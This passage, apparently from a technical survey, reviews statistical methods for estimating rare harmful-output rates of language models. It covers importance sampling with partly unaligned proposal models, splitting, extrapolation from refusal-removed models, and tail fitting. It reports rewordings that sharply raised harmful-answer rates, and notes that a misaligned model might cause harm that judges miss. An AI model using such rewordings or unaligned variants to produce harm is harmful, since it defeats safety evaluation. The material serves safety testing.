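Importance sampling beat extrapolation, but even the best method had more than half the loss of a constant guess. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton used the known true rates to fit a correction for each method. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a developer who doesn't know the true rate can't make the same correction and should expect larger errors.

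Importance sampling also can't help when failures can't be found faster than by trial and error. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, and fails only if the output starts with 30 zero bits. About one input in a billion does this, and there is no known way to find one faster than by trial and error, so no practical proposal distribution can make these failures common. Someone who understood the network could still estimate the failure rate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton use a SHA-256 example to argue that methods based on a model's internals deserve more work, even though these methods performed worse than importance sampling in this comparison.

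Two years later, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, tried to reduce the computation needed for the Metropolis-Hastings search. Each proposed edit normally requires running the whole model forwards and backwards. Their version first discards unpromising edits using a quick gradient-based test, then runs the model only on the rest. Across 350 target rates on a one-layer model, it cut the running time by 16.4% with a similar mean squared error.

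On GPT-2, a larger model from 2019, estimates from both the original search and the faster one deviated significantly from the true rates, and were too low for events near $10^{-9}$. Cao and colleagues suspect that the search rarely reached prompts that produced the target, so the effective sample size was tiny. If so, rejecting bad edits faster won't help much until the search can find good ones.

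### A less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random output is harmful. In the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier, they drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests. They then looked for a way to estimate each request's rate from far fewer answers.

The proposal distribution comes from a version of the same model with its safety training partly suppressed. Three settings control how strongly the safety training is suppressed, how much of the original model's probability is mixed in at each token, and how many tokens are generated before the original model generates the rest of the answer.

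Mixing in the original model at every token satisfies the support condition, but it limits importance weights much less tightly than the defensive mixture of whole rollouts described earlier. With an equal mixture, each token can multiply the weight by up to 2, so the weight of a 200-token answer could in principle reach $2^{200}$. Switching to the original model after ten tokens limits the weight to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, because the remaining tokens have the same probability under the proposal and the original model.

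To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues minimize $D$, the divergence that determines how many draws a proposal needs. Only one part of $D$ depends on the proposal $Q$: the average of $-\ln Q(y)$ over failures as the original model would produce them. They estimate this average with the *cross-entropy method*. They draw $k$ trial outputs using random settings, weight each by $w(y)$ to correct for the way they drew it, and calculate

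$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k w(y_i)\,h(y_i)\,\ln Q(y_i)$$

for every candidate $Q$. The same trial outputs can score all the candidates, so there is no need to sample from each one. They do this on 10% of the requests and use the winning settings for all of them. But only failures count in the sum, so a kind of failure that never appears in the trial has no influence on the choice.

With this proposal, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 naive samples. For example, 500 draws were enough for rates around $10^{-4}$. They also tested two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless requests, flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

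For the rarest failures, 10,000 naive samples are too few to provide a good reference. A request with a true failure rate of $10^{-5}$ has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 samples, in which case Angell and colleagues leave it out of the comparison. Otherwise, its reference rate is at least $10^{-4}$, ten times the true rate. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, only about 56 of the 313 requests produced any harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rest.

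Some published estimates are far too low to check against the reference. The lowest is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, for Phi-4 on one request. At that rate, naive sampling would need 200 billion answers on average to produce one failure. The estimate could be right, but a proposal that misses the most common way of failing would also produce a very low number.

The higher estimates are easier to check. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.19. For each of 100 requests, they then used ordinary sampling to draw 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Rewording raised the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5%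 to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method can therefore find dangerous wordings, even if its smallest estimates remain unverified.

Pernice and Aranguri ran an independent test with much larger reference samples in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They sampled 100,000 answers from Qwen 3 4B to each of 200 harmful prompts. They then took the prompts with no harmful answers in 100 samples and tested which methods could identify those with at least one harmful answer among the 100,000. Importance sampling did worse than their own method, which blends the model with a less safe version, measures how often various blends fail, and extrapolates to the original model.

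This result doesn't show that Angell and colleagues' method fails, because Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe model as a fixed proposal without tuning it. They also scored only how well each method ranked the prompts, so an estimator that was too low by a factor of 1,000 on every prompt would get a perfect score.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events in September 2026 by training the proposal itself. Their method, *Iterative Unalignment*, starts with a copy of the model and changes its weights a little at a time until the event becomes common. Training has to balance two sources of error. If $p_Q$ is the failure rate under the proposal and $V$ is the variance of the failures' importance weights divided by their squared mean, the squared relative standard error of an estimate from $n$ draws is

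$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-p_Q}{p_Q} + \frac{V}{p_Q}\right].$$

The first term is large if the proposal rarely fails, and the second is large if the proposal makes some failures much more common than others. Training the proposal only to produce failures tends to concentrate it on the failures that are easiest to produce, which reduces the first term and increases the second.

At the start of training, almost no sampled outputs contain the event, so they provide little training signal. Yang and colleagues therefore train on a differentiable stand-in for the event, a number that changes smoothly with the proposal's weights. If the event is a story containing the word "Sorceress", the stand-in is the average log-probability of that word across positions. Training can raise this number even if the word has never appeared in a sample.

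The final estimate still uses the real event, so a stand-in that is too broad only wastes draws on outputs outside the event. A stand-in that is too narrow is more dangerous because training may miss part of the event. Yang and colleagues suggest that the stand-in for an agent's destructive action be a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even if many rollouts with that step do no damage.

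A penalty keeps the proposal's next-token probabilities close to the original model's, and the effective sample size controls its strength. The penalty grows when the observed weights are too uneven and shrinks when they are more even than required. Once at least 10% of the outputs in a batch contain the event, the target effective sample size is 10% of the number of events in the batch. This target is loose, since a batch of 128 outputs with 40 events needs an effective sample size of only four. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the observed weights also can't account for ways of producing the event that are missing from the batch.

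### Events with known rates

Yang and colleagues tested 319 combinations of event, model and output length. They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The prompt was fixed, and the outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. In most tests the event was that a chosen token $v$ appeared anywhere in the output, which allowed a very accurate reference:

$$p = E\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}\right].$$

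The formula adds up the probabilities that $v$ first appears at each position $\ell$ of an output of length $L$, given the tokens $y_{<\ell}$ before it. Every ordinary rollout contributes a small positive number, even if it never contains $v$. With 1,024,000 rollouts, the reference estimate had a relative standard error of 0.74% for the rarest GPT-2 event at 50 tokens (rate $4 \times 10^{-9}$) and 1.32% for the rarest Gemma-2 event (rate near $10^{-9}$). Naive sampling would need about $10^{11}$ rollouts to estimate the Gemma-2 rate to within 10%.

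A better estimator than importance sampling already exists for these events, so the experiment is useful only as a test of the method. The reference values were less accurate for events without a convenient formula. Their relative errors were 7% and 9% for the rarest events that required several words, and 4% to 18% for the rarest profanity events, which required a simple classifier's score to exceed a threshold.

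### Quantile log error

A common measure of an estimator's accuracy is its relative mean squared error, the average of $(\hat p/p - 1)^2$ over repeated runs. For rare events, this measure favours estimates that are too low. The squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate ten times too high is 81. An estimator that always returned zero would score 1 and so look better than naive sampling, which would score about 15,600 with 64,000 rollouts at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the event with the worst estimates, most of them far too low, showed the largest improvement over naive sampling by this measure.

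The measured error can also miss rare, very large overestimates. The earlier agent's proposal made deletions common but almost never produced password leaks. In 99.9% of runs its estimate is an eleventh of the true rate, and in the other 0.1% it is about 900 times too high. The true relative mean squared error is about 830, nearly all of it from the rare runs. But a researcher who repeats the estimate 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing none of those runs and measuring an error of only 0.83. Naive sampling with the same number of rollouts has an error of about 9, so the researcher would then think the proposal had reduced the error about elevenfold, when it had increased it about ninetyfold.

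Yang and colleagues instead use *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile over repeated runs of

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right|.$$

A quantile log error of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. Estimates ten times too high and ten times too low count equally, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. In the agent example, the error is 1.04 because almost every estimate is eleven times too low. A hundred repetitions would nearly always reveal this.

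The measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, however bad they are. It also penalizes proposals only lightly for missing part of the event. If a proposal never produced the failures that make up 80% of the total rate, its estimates would converge to a fifth of the true rate, an error of only 0.7. Calculating the error requires the true rate, so developers can't use the measure to judge how far to trust an estimate for a new failure.

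### How much the trained proposals saved

The next table shows the results for GPT-2 events with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, when 95% of estimates have to be within a factor of ten. Each row is a geometric mean over ten events.

| Output length | Naive rollouts needed | Draws needed from the proposal | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
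| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

At 50 tokens, this reduced the computing time from about 25 days to 37 minutes on one processor. The average saving was more than 800-fold at every accuracy level that Yang and colleagues plotted, the strictest of which was an error of about a factor of three. With only 128 draws after training, the average quantile log error for GPT-2 events rarer than $10^{-7}$ was 1.2, so about one estimate in twenty was wrong by a factor of 15 or more. That accuracy is enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

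Importance sampling saves much less time on more common events, because training takes as long as about 46,000 naive rollouts of ten tokens. Naive sampling needs about $3/p$ rollouts for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability $p$, since a single failure in that many rollouts is enough. Naive sampling is therefore faster for ten-token GPT-2 events more common than about one in 15,000.

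More complicated events were also harder to estimate. When three words had to appear in a given order, with a rate of $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$, the method needed 1,152 draws and cut computing time by a factor of 35. When three words could appear in any order, with a rate of $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, it needed 4,096 draws and cut computing time by a factor of 11. The second event can happen in more ways, and the proposal has to cover them all.

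Yang and colleagues also tested the approach of Dorman and colleagues, which changes outputs step by step with a Markov chain instead of training a proposal. The method worked for an event with a rate of $6 \times 10^{-4}$, but its estimate was about a third too low for one at $10^{-5}$, and it never produced any of the three rarer events, despite a slightly larger computing budget. Some chains passed the standard convergence check without ever producing the event.

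### From short outputs to agents

All of these experiments used outputs much shorter than what a modern agent writes in an hour of work. The longest outputs in Yang and colleagues' tests had 50 tokens, while an agent may write many thousands. Small mismatches between the two models' probabilities add up over a long output, as explained earlier, and any reasoning the model writes before it acts counts towards the length. Text that the agent receives from software tools doesn't add to the problem, because a tool's response to a given command has the same probability whichever model issued it, so the two probabilities cancel in the importance weight.

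It is also unclear how well the methods work on the largest models. At the same output length and accuracy, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many draws as GPT-2, perhaps because it chooses from five times as many tokens, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Testing an estimator properly takes far more computing than using it, because researchers have to repeat each estimate many times. Yang and colleagues' main experiments took 25 million runs of a model on batches of 128 outputs.

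A judge's mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in naive sampling. In the agent example, a harmless rollout has a weight of about 1.1 and a deletion $10^{-4}$. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, ten times the true failure rate. A developer can catch such errors by having people check the flagged rollouts with the largest weights. This check doesn't find failures that the judge misses, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that a judge can't recognize.

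The tests with the best reference values involve particular words. For realistic harms, the lowest reference values are about $10^{-4}$ in the tests by Angell and colleagues and $10^{-5}$ in the one by Pernice and Aranguri. Nobody has yet shown that importance sampling gives the right answer for a realistic failure with a rate of one in a million or lower.

Both methods also require the model's weights to build the proposal and calculate the probability of each output, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use them. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that require only writing the beginning of the model's answer and reading its token probabilities. A developer could offer this access without releasing the weights.

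## Reaching rare failures through intermediate steps

Importance sampling tries to make a one-in-a-million failure common in a single jump, and it depends on someone finding a good proposal. *Multilevel splitting* gets there in stages. It finds rollouts that come somewhat close to failing, varies them to find others that come closer, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. To do this, it needs a score $S(y)$ for how close each rollout $y$ comes. If a rollout fails when its score reaches $b_m$, and $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_m$ are thresholds on the way there, then

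$$p = P(S \ge b_1)\,\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(S \ge b_j \mid S \ge b_{j-1}).$$

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample even when $p$ is tiny.

### Six steps of one in ten

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a widely used version, *subset simulation*, in 2001. With 1,000 rollouts per stage, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 rollouts from the model and score them.
2. Set a threshold that only the 100 highest scores pass, and discard the other 900 rollouts.
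3. Make small random changes to the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 rollouts again. If a change takes a rollout below the threshold, keep the previous version instead.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 rollouts are failures.
5. Multiply the final share of failures by 0.1 for each threshold along the way.

At a failure rate of $10^{-6}$, a typical run uses five thresholds and 10% of the rollouts in the last set fail, so the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$. The first set takes 1,000 rollouts and the other five take 900 new ones each, for a total of 5,500.

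Step 3 uses a Markov chain that accepts or rejects changes to the copies so that rollouts above the threshold keep the relative probabilities they have under the model. If the copies never changed, the fourth set would be 1,000 copies of the best rollout from the first.

If the rollouts in each set were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. Six of these add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative standard error of 23%. The table shows how many rollouts this precision takes at different failure rates.

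| Failure rate | Steps | Rollouts with splitting | Rollouts with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3 | 1,400 | 18,500 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6 | 5,500 | 18.5 million |
| $10^{-9}$ | 9 | 12,300 | 18.5 billion |

The computation needed for splitting grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while naive sampling needs ten times as much for each added step. In practice the reduction is smaller because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. If this resemblance quadrupled the variance of the last five factors, the relative error at $10^{-6}$ would be 43%, and splitting would reduce the computation about 960-fold instead of 3,400-fold.

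### Failures without warning signs

Splitting works only if the score rises on the way to the failure. Suppose an agent deletes a database once in a million uses, after increasingly reckless commands that raise the score. It also leaks a password once in a million uses, with nothing unusual beforehand. The total failure rate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Rollouts that are a small change away from a leak look like any others, so step 2 usually discards them. If changes to the survivors produce leaks no more often than new rollouts do, about 99.5% of runs never contain a leak, and their estimates are around $10^{-6}$, half the true rate. In one run in a thousand, a leak appears among the first 1,000 rollouts. It outscores everything else, and its copies can fill the top tenth after two thresholds, which gives an estimate of about $10^{-3}$, 500 times too high. As with importance sampling, the usual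 run gives an estimate that is too low and contains no sign of the error.

Many failures also lack a usable score. The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiments can give only five scores, and nearly every answer from a safe model scores 0. The 100th highest of 1,000 scores is then also 0, so the threshold cannot rise.

Yang and colleagues consider the ideal score for an unfinished output, which is the probability that the model will go on to fail. Before the first token, this probability is $p$, so calculating the score means estimating $p$, which is the original problem. Training another model to predict the score requires examples of failures, and ordinary sampling produces only one per $1/p$ rollouts on average.

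### Very long answers from random prompts

Answer length is a natural score because there are many lengths between a normal answer and a runaway one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. Their method, RareTrap, requires only sending prompts and reading answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

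Words can't change in small increments, so RareTrap varies numbers instead. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses the vocabulary of a small open model to convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens. Small changes to the numbers can replace some tokens and leave others unchanged.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. The estimated failure rate was $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$, based on 3,700 answers. Naive sampling would have found about one failure in that many answers. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, runaway or repetitive answers were so common that 200 ordinary samples were enough.

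Eshra and colleagues also compared RareTrap with naive sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling. They claim no accuracy beyond the range of these comparisons, and the lowest estimate they report is $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so the tests provide little evidence about RareTrap's accuracy for one-in-a-million failures.

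The rates also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of repetitive answers was 5.0% with prompts built from one small model's vocabulary and 0.09% with prompts built from another's. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. RareTrap can compare models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues stress that it doesn't estimate how often users will see the failure.

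### Splitting on a model's internal activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, avoids the problem of changing text by changing the model's internal activations. It addresses Wu and Hilton's question of how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. In the small transformers they used, the last layer condenses the prompt into 512 numbers, from which the model computes a *logit* for each token. The token with the highest logit is the most probable. The paper's method, GA-AMLS, uses the target token's logit minus the highest other logit as its score, so the target token is the most probable when the score is above zero.

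To vary the 512 numbers realistically, GA-AMLS models their distribution. It runs ordinary prompts, rescales the activations to remove correlations, and fits a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate. The estimated failure rate is therefore a probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it counts may not correspond to any prompt. The paper attributes some severe underestimates to poor fit in the tails and finds little evidence that longer chains would have helped.

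The tests used Wu and Hilton's models, prompt distributions and range of rates. For the rarest tokens, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often found no prompt that produced the token, so they returned zero. One of their extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the true rates on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. It had lower squared error on a log scale than the extrapolation method for all three models, but the extrapolation method did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily.

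### Scoring an estimate of zero

The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, a problem that Wu and Hilton avoided with their correction based on the true rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead proposes a loss that is always finite, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*:

$$p^{\,a-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-a}\,dt.$$

The exponent $a$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $a = 2$, this is the Itakura-Saito loss. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $a = 1.5$, the loss is 2.96 for an estimate that is either ten times too high or ten times too low.

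The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. At the paper's setting for $a = 1.5$, the penalty is 30 if the true rate is $10^{-9}$, about the same as for an estimate 290 times too high. If the true rate is $10^{-5}$, the penalty is about 3,400. The paper reports that its rankings of the methods stayed the same when $\varepsilon$ varied over four orders of magnitude.

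The paper describes the loss as *proper*, which means that an estimator does best on average by reporting the rate it expects. This is true of the integral alone, but when the estimator is uncertain, multiplying by $p^{\,a-2}$ makes it false unless $a = 2$, where the factor equals 1. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected rate is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, but at $a = 1.5$ the report with the lowest expected loss is $10^{-7}$, fifty times lower. At this setting, the loss treats errors in both directions equally on a log scale but rewards methods for guessing low when they are uncertain.

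### Moving effort to promising partial outputs

A language model generates text from left to right, so splitting can also be applied to unfinished outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs in parallel and pause at regular intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they are to fail. They then give each group about the same number of continuations.

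Weights correct for oversampling the outputs that look dangerous. Suppose there are 100 unfinished outputs with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look dangerous. Resampling produces 50 dangerous outputs and 50 ordinary ones, and each group keeps its total weight. Each dangerous output then has a weight of $0.02/50 = 0.0004$, and each ordinary one has $0.98/50 = 0.0196$. If five dangerous ones end in failure and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is $5 \times 0.0004 = 0.002$. This estimate, the sum of the failures' weights, is unbiased however the outputs are grouped.

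Unlike subset simulation, this method keeps sampling ordinary outputs, so it can still find failures that occur without warning signs. But in the example it samples only 50 ordinary outputs instead of 98, and each failure found among them adds 0.0196 to the estimate.

The judge's score is a poor basis for grouping outputs early on, when they contain only a few words, so Liu and colleagues first group them by the similarity of the model's internal activations and switch to the judge's score later. The table shows results for toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters, using 14,336 samples per run. The reference rate is $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, and the last column gives the number of naive samples equivalent to one sample.

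| How outputs are grouped | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Worth in naive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then score | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.16 |
| Score only | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.38 |
| At random | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.18 |

Good grouping halved the number of samples needed for a given variance, but poor grouping was worse than naive sampling. Variance understates the benefit of good grouping, because naive sampling would return zero in 84% of runs of this size, while the best grouping did so in about 3%.

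Liu and colleagues emphasize that their averages fall within 4% of the reference for the grouping in the table and within 1% for another. But the reference comes from about 13 failures in a million naive samples, so its standard error is 28%, which is too large to confirm such close agreement.

They also tested harmful requests on an 8B Llama model, but the failures in their main results were too common to be a demanding test of the method. For requests to write disinformation, the failure rate was 2.6%. The weighted method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the standard error of 0.50 that naive sampling would have had at the same sample size of 1,024.

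The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. The method estimated $2.85 \times 10^{-4}$ without drawing new samples. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling gave only $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, because its proposal distribution concentrated on failures under the old definition.

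### Rewriting outputs with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues instead vary finished outputs. They cut an output at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result so that each output $y$ with score $S(y)$ appears in proportion to $P(y)\,e^{bS(y)}$. They raise $b$ in ten steps to favour higher scores, then combine the outputs from every step with ordinary samples to reconstruct the original distribution. The method only requires a way to have the model continue a given text, so it works without access to the model's weights.

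Dorman and colleagues applied their method to a story model with 8 million parameters to estimate how often its children's stories become very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could measure. But in the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long. The researchers conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude, but they had no independent values to check them against. Many of the hardest-to-read stories were just repeated syllables, yet the model assigned them high probability.

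Yang and colleagues found, in the check on events with known rates described earlier, that their chains never produced any event rarer than about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to small changes rarely finding isolated ways of producing the event. Their results also suggest that the values of $b$ were too small. The event with a rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ appeared in only $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ of the sampled outputs, about six times its natural rate. With the same sixfold increase, even if the chains moved freely, 128,000 outputs would contain the next rarer event 1.3 times on average and the two rarest less than 0.1 times each. They used the same ten values of $b$ for every event, so larger values might have worked better.

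### Extrapolating from a less safe model

The intermediate steps can also be models instead of rollouts. Pernice and Aranguri blend Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token, they mix the two models' logits,

$$\ell_s = (1-s)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}} + s\,\ell_{\text{original}},$$

and sample the next token from the result. At $s = 0$ this is the less safe model, and at $s = 1$ it is the original. They found that once fewer than half of the answers to a prompt are harmful, the logarithm of the harmful share falls roughly in a straight line as $s$ increases.

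Their method, *Logit Path Extrapolation*, starts at $s = 0.95$ and moves towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half the answers are harmful. It then moves back with up to 100 rollouts per step and stops when a step produces no harmful answers. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates. If 30% of answers are harmful at $s = 0.5$ and 3% at $s = 0.7$, the line predicts 0.3% at $s = 0.9$ and about 0.1% for the original model.

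This took up to 30 times fewer rollouts than naive sampling to do equally well at the prompt ranking described earlier, but that ranking doesn't test whether the rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri plot predicted and measured rates for some prompts but give no overall measure of error, so the 30-fold reduction doesn't apply to estimating the rates themselves.

The stopping rule is one likely source of error. If the true rate at some step is 0.5%, then 100 rollouts contain no harmful answer 61% of the time, and the method leaves that step out of the fit. When a harmful answer does appear, the measured rate is at least 1%, or at least twice the true rate. The lowest points used in the fit therefore tend to be too high, which flattens the line and raises the estimate for the original model.

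A larger error in the other direction is possible if removing refusals doesn't affect every kind of failure. Suppose harmful compliance falls along a straight line to one in a million at the original model, while every blend leaks a password once in 10,000 uses. The leaks would hardly change the measured rates used for the fit, where at least one answer in 100 is harmful. The line would therefore predict a total failure rate of one in a million, about a hundred times too low.

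## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

Pernice and Aranguri extend a straight line because one fits the prompts they examined, but they have no theoretical reason to expect it to continue. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect the far tail to follow one particular family of curves. A developer can fit such a curve to the largest losses in a test and use it to estimate how often even larger ones will occur.

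The central result is the *Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem* from the 1970s. Choose a threshold $u$ and call the amount by which a loss exceeds it the *excess*. If $u$ is high enough, the excesses of almost any common loss distribution approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with a scale $\beta$ and a tail index $\xi$:

$$P(L-u>y \mid L>u) \;\approx\; \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \text{or } e^{-y/\beta} \text{ if } \xi=0.$$

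More exactly, with a suitable $\beta$ for each $u$, the largest difference between the two sides over all $y$ shrinks to zero as $u$ approaches the top of the distribution. The theorem requires only that the largest of $n$ losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, converge to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. Troop, Godin and Yu note that essentially all distributions in common use meet this condition.

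The tail is a power law if $\xi$ is positive and exponential if $\xi$ is zero. If $\xi$ is negative, no loss can exceed $u-\beta/\xi$.

The generalized Pareto family appears because it keeps the same form when the threshold is raised. If the excesses over $u$ follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape $\xi$ and scale $\beta$, so do the excesses over any higher threshold $v$, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\beta+\xi(v-u)$. Any limiting distribution must have this property, and no other family does.

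### From excesses to VaR and CVaR

The *peaks-over-threshold* method puts the theorem to work:

1. Choose a threshold $u$ that $k$ of the $n$ losses exceed.
2. Find the values of $\beta$ and $\xi$ that make the $k$ observed excesses most likely. The equations have no closed-form solution, but standard software solves them.
3. Estimate the probability of exceeding $u$ as $k/n$, and multiply it by the fitted curve to get the probability of any larger loss.

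Setting the probability in step 3 equal to $\alpha$ and solving for the loss gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{k}{n\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The excesses over VaR follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale $\beta+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)$. The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by $1-\xi$, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{\beta+\xi(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi}, \qquad \xi<1.$$

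Suppose 50 of 1,000 losses exceed $u$, the fitted scale is 1, and the developer wants the average loss over the worst one in 10,000 uses. The test has only about a 10% chance of including even one such use, so the result depends heavily on the fitted $\xi$.

| Fitted $\xi$ | VaR above $u$ | CVaR above $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 27.5 | 47.6 |
| 0.6 | 67.7 | 172 |

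For a large sample, the standard error of the fitted $\xi$ is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.17 for 50 excesses and $\xi = 0.2$. A developer whose fit gives 0.2 therefore can't rule out 0.4, which would nearly triple the CVaR.

The errors in $\beta$ and $\xi$ partly offset each other, because $\beta$ tends to be underestimated when $\xi$ is overestimated. Troop, Godin and Yu's variance formula accounts for this and gives the CVaR of 16.7 a standard error of about 11. The usual 95% interval would run from 5 below the threshold to 39 above it. CVaR can't lie below a threshold that VaR exceeds, so the normal approximation is poor here as well.

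The plug-in CVaR would be the largest of the 1,000 losses. If the true $\xi$ is 0.2, this averages only about 7.7 above $u$, less than half the true value. The fitted curve removes most of that bias if the generalized Pareto shape is right, but it still takes about 46,000 rollouts to reduce the standard error to 10% of the CVaR's height above $u$, compared with about 180,000 for the plug-in estimator.

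### Choosing the threshold

The theorem holds in the limit of high thresholds, but a real test has to use a finite threshold $u$. If $u$ is too low, the estimates are biased because the excesses include ordinary losses that don't follow the limiting shape. Raising $u$ reduces this bias, but if it is too high, few excesses remain and the estimates vary widely from test to test.

How quickly the bias shrinks depends on a second parameter of the loss distribution, $\rho$, which is zero or negative. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the bias in $\xi$ is roughly proportional to $(k/n)^{-\rho}$. If a developer raises the threshold until only a tenth as many losses exceed it, the standard error of $\xi$ triples. The bias falls by 90% if $\rho=-1$, but by only 44% if $\rho=-0.25$.

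A common check is to refit the curve at several thresholds and look for a range where $\xi$ stays about the same. Someone has to judge where that range lies, which is impractical when the loss distribution keeps changing. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses an automatic sequence of goodness-of-fit tests instead, because the threshold has to be chosen repeatedly while an agent learns.

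Troop, Godin and Yu instead estimate the bias and subtract it, which lets them use a lower threshold and more of the data. They first estimate $\rho$ and the size $A$ of the remaining deviation from the limiting shape, using the logarithms of the largest losses. They then correct the fitted tail index,

$$\hat\xi=\hat\xi_{\text{fit}}-\hat A\,\frac{1+\hat\xi_{\text{fit}}}{(1-\hat\rho)(1+\hat\xi_{\text{fit}}-\hat\rho)},$$

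and make a similar correction to $\beta$. The CVaR formula would still be slightly wrong even with perfect parameters, because the true tail isn't exactly generalized Pareto, so they estimate that gap too and subtract it from the result.

The simulations covered 15 heavy-tailed distributions at $\alpha$ = 0.2%, with 1,000 samples from each. The corrected estimator had a lower root-mean-square error than both the uncorrected fit and the plug-in average, except in a few cases with the smallest samples (5,000 losses). The plug-in average was sometimes less biased, but it varied more. Correction helped most when $\rho$ was close to zero, where the uncorrected fit was worst.

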